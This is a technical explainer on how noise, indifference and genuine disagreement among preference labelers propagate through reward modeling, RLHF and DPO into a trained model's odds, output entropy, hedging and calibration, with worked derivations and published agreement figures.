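# Whether noise and disagreement among labelers become hedging or randomness in trained models

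## How preference labels shape a model's answers

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which labelers read a prompt and two candidate answers and mark the better one. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these marks and use them to adjust the model toward the kind of answer labelers chose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

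Preference labels are noisy because labelers misread, choose at random between answers they like equally, and disagree with each other. It is natural to expect a model trained on these labels to vary its answers more between attempts or word them more cautiously. Whether it does depends on the steps between a label and an answer. Settling the question also requires distinguishing several meanings of "uncertain".

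In a toy example, the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the two candidate answers are "Paris" and "Lyon". Current models can already answer this question, but the example keeps the arithmetic simple.

### From a choice to a score

People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that labelers compare answers in pairs because numerical grades tend to be inconsistent. Early work at Anthropic had labelers use an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the reward training used only which answer they preferred. A label only ranks the two answers against each other, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, just less so than the other.

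In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that later work started from. They built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the *reference model*, the model before preference tuning. Labelers then ranked sets of four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

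To turn choices into something an algorithm can maximize, developers assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its *reward*, and that differences in reward govern what labelers choose. The *Bradley-Terry model* supplies the rule:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference in reward is the log-odds of the preference. If "Paris" scores 2 and "Lyon" scores 1, a labeler picks "Paris" with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

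That 73% could describe one labeler who wavers or a population in which 27 people out of 100 firmly prefer "Lyon", and the formula is the same either way. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability over the random choice of which human to ask. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), standard practice instead treats labelers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth.

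A *reward model* learns the scores. Developers take a language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust it to minimize this loss over all the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If "Paris" scores 2 and "Lyon" scores 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label that prefers "Paris" and 1.31 for one that prefers "Lyon". Training on a "Paris" label widens the gap between the scores, and training on a "Lyon" label narrows it. Halpern and colleagues stress that the labels cover only a sparse sample of all possible prompts and answers. Most of the scores a reward model later gives are therefore extrapolated from comparisons on other text.

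### From scores to a tuned policy

Researchers call a language model a *policy* when they view it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, answers "Paris" in 70% of samples and "Lyon" in 30%. The last step of RLHF looks for a new policy that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the reference:

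$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The *KL coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Notation varies between papers. Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for the same coefficient, while Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse.

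During InstructGPT's training, the model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training code subtracted a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) for drift from the reference model. The proximal policy optimization algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters to favor answers with a higher net score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing drift. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. With $\beta$ at zero, the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however slim its lead, so an optimizer that produced this collapse would be working correctly.

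With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact formula. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and collect terms, and what remains is a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so that distribution is the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

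The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then uses $Z(x)$ to rescale the results so that they add up to one. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the result as the reference reweighted by reward. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

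In the toy case, the reference model favors "Paris" over "Lyon" by 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1, and the reward for "Paris" is one point higher. At $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and the tuned policy answers "Paris" in 86% of samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, they grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy answers "Lyon" about twice in 100,000 samples. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so a modest majority among labelers can become near-certainty in the policy. These figures describe the optimal policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

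### Direct preference optimization

The formula also works in reverse. If the reward determines the best policy, then the best policy reveals the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues used this to merge the two training steps into one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z(x)\, \pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What is left is a loss on the policy itself, the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

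$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The quantity in square brackets is the *margin*, which measures how much more the tuned model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, in log-odds. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. At the start, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The update is strong while the margin is negative and weakens as the margin becomes more positive.

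The DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of the two answers. In practice, the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected one falling faster, and Lambert notes that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training pairs. A DPO run could raise the odds of "Paris" relative to "Lyon" while also making "Marseille" more common.

Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds, so the closed-form optimum is then the target of both. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, two model families from late 2025, still used DPO, alone or combined with a related loss. Lambert considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one. Most popular DPO datasets now contain a strong model's judgments instead of human ones. The formulas cover only preference tuning, but a released model's behavior also reflects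 other training stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Four properties of a tuned model

When asked for the capital of France, one model might always answer "Probably Paris", while another might answer "Paris" in 70% of samples and "Lyon" in 30%, without qualification in either case. An observer might call either model unsure, but the first hedges without randomness and the second is random without hedging. Four separate measurements distinguish them.

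*Decisiveness* is how lopsided the policy's odds are between competing answers. The 70/30 model has odds of 2.3 to 1 for Paris. The "Probably Paris" model never outputs another city, so it is as decisive as a model can be. Preference training affects decisiveness most directly, because the margin is the change in the log of these odds from the reference model to the tuned one.

*Output entropy* is how much the answers vary when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly. The usual formula is $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$, in bits. It gives zero for the "Probably Paris" model and 0.88 for the 70/30 model. With only two short answers available, low entropy means nearly the same thing as high decisiveness. Longer answers can also vary in wording, which raises entropy without making the model less decisive. A model that always names Paris, but in any of a hundred equally likely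 phrasings, is completely decisive about the city and still has an entropy of 6.6 bits. Sampling settings also affect how much the answers vary. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable next token, the 70/30 model would answer "Paris" every time, although the odds in the underlying policy would not change.

*Verbal hedging* means words inside an answer that express doubt or present several views. Users can see it in a single sample, but randomness is much harder to notice, because someone who asks the 70/30 model once may get "Lyon" with no warning. Hedging can also be a nuisance. Ouyang and colleagues list among InstructGPT's flaws that it could "give long hedging answers to simple questions". As an example of the opposite problem, Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should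 not assert it in half of its answers. A model that did so would accurately reproduce the division in the population, but none of its answers would express doubt.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. Measuring it takes many answers. If the 70/30 model is well calibrated, its favorite answer is correct on about 70% of the questions where it gives that answer a 70% probability. If the favorite is correct on 95% of them, the model is underconfident. The same test applies to words. "Probably" expresses the right amount of confidence if about three in four of the answers it accompanies are correct, and too little if nearly all of them are. Either model could therefore be well or badly calibrated, however it answers the question about France. A model's wording can also conflict with its probabilities. The "Probably Paris" model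 puts all its probability on a single answer, but the wording of that answer expresses doubt.

The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a rate that Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. In the closed-form optimum, labeler noise can directly affect the odds between answers, because labels set the gap in reward and that gap sets the odds. Noise has no such direct effect on the use of the word "probably", because an answer containing that word gains probability only by earning a high reward itself. Which of the four properties, if any, does labeler noise change?

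## Error, indifference and disagreement in preference labels

Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one, and 70 mark the long one as better. The other 30 labels could be mistakes by people who prefer the long answer but misread the question or clicked the wrong button. The two answers could also be so close that many labelers see no real difference and guess because the form requires a choice. Or 30 people may prefer short answers and would choose the short one again if asked.

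A developer has reason to remove mistaken labels, give near-ties little weight and take a stable minority preference seriously, but ordinary preference data doesn't show which of these cases a pair falls into.

### Three sources of the same split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a mathematical account of the problem. In their model, each labeler has a stable type that sets the chance of preferring the first answer, the second or neither. A form that forces a choice turns each "neither" into a fair coin toss. Applied to a 70/30 split, the model gives these figures:

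| How the split arises | Same person, asked twice, gives opposite labels | Would press a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes: everyone prefers the long answer, but 30% of labels come out reversed | 42% | 0% |
| Near-tie: each labeler sees no difference 60% of the time and guesses | 42% | 60% |
| Stable tastes: 70 people always prefer the long answer and 30 the short one | 0% | 0% |

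In every row, two different labelers disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the split but not its source. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because all three cases produce votes in the same proportions.

Asking the same person twice reveals stable tastes, and offering a "no preference" option reveals near-ties. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per pair, a rule that used only those labels did about as well as chance at deciding whether to remove noise, personalize answers or ask for more information. Adding repeated labels and a no-preference option made the decision reliable.

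Asking labelers the same question twice has limits, though. The proof assumes that a labeler's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but people may remember what they chose. Someone with a fixed misconception will also make the same mistake twice, so the error looks the same as a stable preference.

A dataset with one label per pair holds even less information, because it doesn't record how labelers would split on any pair. A reward model can only infer the split from labels on similar pairs. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a related limit. If each person supplies a limited number of two-way comparisons, even data from infinitely many people doesn't reveal how their preferences differ, but rankings of three or more answers do.

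### How flips change a split

Let $p$ be the share of labelers who truly prefer answer A to answer B. Let the *flip rate*, $\varepsilon$, be the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the labeler's true preference, and assume it is the same whichever answer the labeler prefers. A recorded vote for A can then arise in two ways. Either the labeler prefers A and the label is right, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, or the labeler prefers B and the label is reversed, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. The observed share of votes for A is the sum:

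$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of labelers prefer A, 10% prefer B, and 20% of labels are flipped by mistake, A's share of the votes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Of every 100 votes, 26 are then for B, of which 18 are mistakes by people who prefer A and 8 are from people who prefer B. Deleting all 26 would remove most of the mistakes, but also most of the genuine minority.

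The formula can also be written as $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips move the split toward 50/50, here reducing the majority's share from 40 points above 50% to 24 points above. The majority preference doesn't change as long as the flip rate is below one half.

The true split is $p = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, but calculating it requires knowing the flip rate $\varepsilon$. An observed 74/26 split means a true split of 74/26 if no labels are flipped, 80/20 if 10% are, 90/10 if 20% are, and unanimous agreement if 26% are. Training losses that correct for flips also need an outside estimate of the flip rate.

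### How often labelers agree

Published agreement rates show how much labels vary, but not whether the variation comes from error, indifference or disagreement. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate would result if they all had the same preference on every pair but each recorded the wrong choice about 16% of the time. It would also result if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

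Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset had lower agreement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time. The team chose workers largely for their writing quality and didn't screen them for agreement. The team also left out comparisons where the worker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have removed many near-ties but also hides how common they were.

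Careful supervision raises agreement but still leaves much disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2020 project whose researchers gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Researchers and labelers agreed 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 70% agreement between human annotators and domain experts, and about 64% between a group of AI annotators and domain experts.

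Some disagreement comes from the question labelers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall judgment agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. An overall judgment also requires labelers to weigh the two against each other, and people weigh them differently.

Datasets with several labels per pair show how often annotators disagree. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could also declare a tie. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual labels from both datasets. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or only a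 slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator considered the first answer significantly better and at least one other considered the second significantly better.

They also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They used a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and it was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

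*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had reported a much higher figure, with kappa for helpfulness scores rising from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791 in the final data. Part of the gain came from clearer guidelines. Much of the rest came from selection, because the team kept the three scores most in agreement for each answer, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and removed the most disputed samples. About half of the annotations were removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of subjectivity or individual preference, so the higher kappa may partly reflect the removal of genuine disagreement. The kappa also describes scores for single answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured preferences between two.

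Near-ties are common when labelers can report them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.32% of MultiPref annotations are ties, after removing very long texts. Without a tie option, labelers would have had to choose one side in each of these cases.

### Automatic estimates of label error

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated error rates without asking anyone to relabel the data. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, on five public datasets:

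| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures may include minority preferences as well as errors, so they are not flip rates. A model trained on many similar pairs learns what most labelers prefer, so a label that reflects a minority taste conflicts with its predictions. If 30% of labelers sincerely prefer short answers, the program may flag many of their labels even though none contains an error. The program also misses errors when most labelers fall for the same confident falsehood, because their labels look clean and the one careful labeler's looks wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering method assumes clean labels are more consistent across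 similar texts than noisy ones.

Another problem with the HH-RLHF figure is that Pan and colleagues treat each answer separately as good or bad, but HH-RLHF's workers only compared answers. A mediocre answer can beat a poor one and lose to an excellent one, so similar answers can end up with opposite labels even when no worker made a mistake. This probably inflates the estimate, but the page of results doesn't show by how much.

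### Why labelers disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why labelers disagreed, and identified ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

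| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
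| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Falsehoods or faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. In HelpSteer2, someone asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

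Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. They then test whether reward models reflect these disagreements.

The evidence for the conclusion is indirect. The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, and no category covers labelers' own mistakes. Someone looking for a reason why two people might differ will often find one, so a careless click on a pair of answers of unequal length could easily be classified as a disagreement about length. Still, the disputed pairs so often differ in ways that people plausibly care about that it is hard to treat all disagreement as random label flips.

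### Labels with no preference behind them

A labeler may also have no opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that people often answer questions they have no view on. Many gave essentially unrelated answers when asked again months later. Political scientists call these responses *non-attitudes*. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording the question can change the answer.

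Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that used a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. In 16.7% of comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

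The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Uniform random flips would leave the majority unchanged in a large enough sample, but random scoring pulls ratings toward the middle of the scale, so noise could still explain part of the 13-point gap.

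One objection is that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences but not for non-attitudes, where there is nothing to learn. They reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also concede that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than rating harm, and that it is still unknown how common the problem is. The 44 PRISM cases can't be used to estimate this because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

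The two studies are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues examined disagreement between people and Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistency within one person. Separating the sources of disagreement would require measuring both on the same pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators for widely used preference datasets rarely judge the same output twice, so the shares of disagreement due to mistakes, guesses and stable tastes remain unknown.

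### What a single score represents

Standard reward training fits one score per answer, whatever made the labelers disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score means when labelers have opposing tastes. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the labeler was or which instructions they followed.

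The scores a reward model learns from preference labels provably rank answers by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% mildly prefer an answer without the grant and 20% badly need the one that includes it. The labels split 80/20, and the answer without the grant gets a fitted score that is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. That gap would be the same if the 20% barely cared. The answer that mentions the grant could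 have the higher average benefit, but the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data.

With three answers, the score can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its Borda count is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7. B therefore gets the highest score, although A wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this failure as a known weakness of Borda voting. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these splits gives scores that predict 42% of labelers will prefer A to B, when 60% do. If labelers had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher.

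Ordinary error is less damaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, the fitted scores still rank answers by average value, under mild conditions on the noise. This result doesn't cover opposed standards, such as the two in HH-RLHF, where some workers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels. The figure was 25.1% for the combined model, which was trained without information about which standard each label reflected.

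## How a split among labelers becomes the model's odds

If 74% of labels favor answer A and 26% favor answer B, the optimal policy under the standard training objective gives B far less than 26% of the time. With a typical KL coefficient and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, it gives B about once in 35,000 samples.

### Deriving the odds

Take one prompt with two possible answers, and let $q$ be the share of recorded labels that favor A. For this pair, reward training has only one number to fit, the gap $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$. Averaged over the labels, the loss is

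$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. The predicted share then equals the real one, and the gap equals the labelers' log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A 74/26 split gives a gap of 1.05, and a 90/10 split gives 2.20.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Dividing A's probability by B's removes the rescaling factor and leaves

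$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy's odds equal the labelers' odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the reference odds. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent result, that A's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,q^{1/\beta}$. Both results apply to DPO as well as RLHF, because the two methods have the same optimum.

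At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the labelers' odds are raised to the tenth power. If ten labels are drawn at random, the result is the chance that all ten favor A divided by the chance that all ten favor B. Even a modest majority for A makes the first chance much larger than the second. In an example from Slocum and colleagues with the same $\beta$, 80% of people prefer one answer. The odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, the low end of the usual range, the exponent is 100.

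The derivation requires the share of labels across many labelers. If a pair has only one label, the recorded share is 100% or 0%, and fitting that pair alone would push the odds to infinity or zero. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as if everyone agreed. The calculations here assume that the reward model has recovered the split among labelers from similar pairs.

### Clean and noisy labels compared

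In the earlier example, 90% of labelers truly prefer A, and a 20% flip rate turns the recorded split into 74/26. With an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, clean labels give odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1, for A, while noisy labels give $(74/26)^{10}$, or about 35,000 to 1.

The noise cuts the policy's log-odds by more than half, from 22.0 to 10.5, but the change is almost impossible to see in samples. Someone who drew 1,000 answers from the noisily trained policy would have about a 3% chance of getting B even once. Output entropy is below a thousandth of a bit with or without the noise.

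The KL coefficient determines whether the difference is visible:

| $\beta$ | B's share of samples, clean labels (90/10) | B's share of samples, noisy labels (74/26) | Split at which B reaches 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 11% | 75/25 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 35,000 | 55.5/44.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 in $10^{95}$ | 1 in $10^{45}$ | 50.5/49.5 |

The last column uses the formula in reverse, to get the labelers' odds from the policy's. B appears in more than 10% of samples only if the policy's odds for A are below 9 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the labelers' odds must then be below $9^{0.1}$, or 1.246, which corresponds to a split of about 55.5/44.5. Reducing a true 90/10 split to that level would require flipping about 43% of labels. That is close to the 50% at which labels become random, and far above the roughly 16% that would explain all the disagreement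 among InstructGPT's labelers.

Noise matters more when labelers are already closely divided. Suppose the true split between A and B is 60/40, and errors flip 20% of the labels, narrowing it to 56/44. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's share of samples rises from 1.7% to 8.2%. With this objective, visible randomness comes mainly from near-ties, where ordinary labeling error adds to it.

Slocum and colleagues argue that the same mechanism removes harmless variety. They expect the optimal policy to pick one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people don't care which is used and the labels should therefore split about evenly. The formula supports this only when the split is slightly uneven, because an exact tie leaves the reference odds unchanged. A 51/49 split produces a 60/40 policy at $\beta = 0.1$ and a 98/2 policy at $\beta = 0.01$.

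### Reproducing the split

At $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 1, so with an even reference the policy's odds equal the labelers' odds. The policy gives B in 10% of samples after training on clean labels and in 26% after training on noisy ones. In this setting, noisy labels make the model more random, as one would expect.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy *preference matching* if its probabilities are the ones the reward model implies:

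$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. They wanted to know what would have to replace the KL penalty to make this policy optimal. Suppose training maximizes the average of $r + R(\pi)$, where $R$ is an unknown function of the probability that the policy gives to the answer. If the possible answers have probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, the objective is $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$, and the probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this expression must have the same value for every answer:

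$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$$

A preference-matching policy has $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives an equation for $R$ alone:

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0, \qquad \text{with solutions} \qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect the optimum, because $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does $C_2/\pi$ once it is multiplied by $\pi$ and summed. The remaining term is $-\log \pi$, and its average over the policy's answers is the policy's entropy. The objective that reproduces the split is therefore reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy.

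The KL penalty already contains an entropy term:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \cdot \text{entropy of } \pi \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Unlike the preference-matching term, the KL penalty gives the entropy a weight of $\beta$ instead of 1 and has a second part that pulls the policy toward answers the reference model favors. The two objectives agree only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every possible answer the same probability, which no trained language model does. Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, weights the entropy and the pull toward the reference model separately.

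Researchers explain the lopsidedness differently. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as opposing the collapse. The formula supports the second explanation, since removing the penalty would leave B with no probability. But the criticism of the penalty is partly right, because a single coefficient controls both variety and closeness to the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target distribution, and that a weak penalty tends to concentrate it.

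Preference matching proved hard to apply to text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the entropy term in place of the KL penalty, it stopped producing readable sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is token by token, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They suspect this happened because there are so many possible strings. Nearly all of them are meaningless, reward models aren't reliable on them, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability across them.

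Xiao and colleagues' remedy applies the entropy term only to answers that the reference model gives more than a threshold probability, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest. They measured success by the KL divergence between the tuned model's relative odds on pairs of answers and the reward model's, where zero means an exact match. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the new method, which is closer but still far from exact. However, output entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and average answer length more than doubled. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on answers that were already probable. In text, then, matching the reward model's odds on sampled pairs more closely doesn't guarantee more varied output.

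Matching the split isn't always desirable either. In the running example, most votes for B are mistakes, and a policy that matched the labels would reproduce them. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues note that when the disagreement is random error, a small $\beta$ removes it, much as a majority vote would. But a small $\beta$ also suppresses minority tastes.

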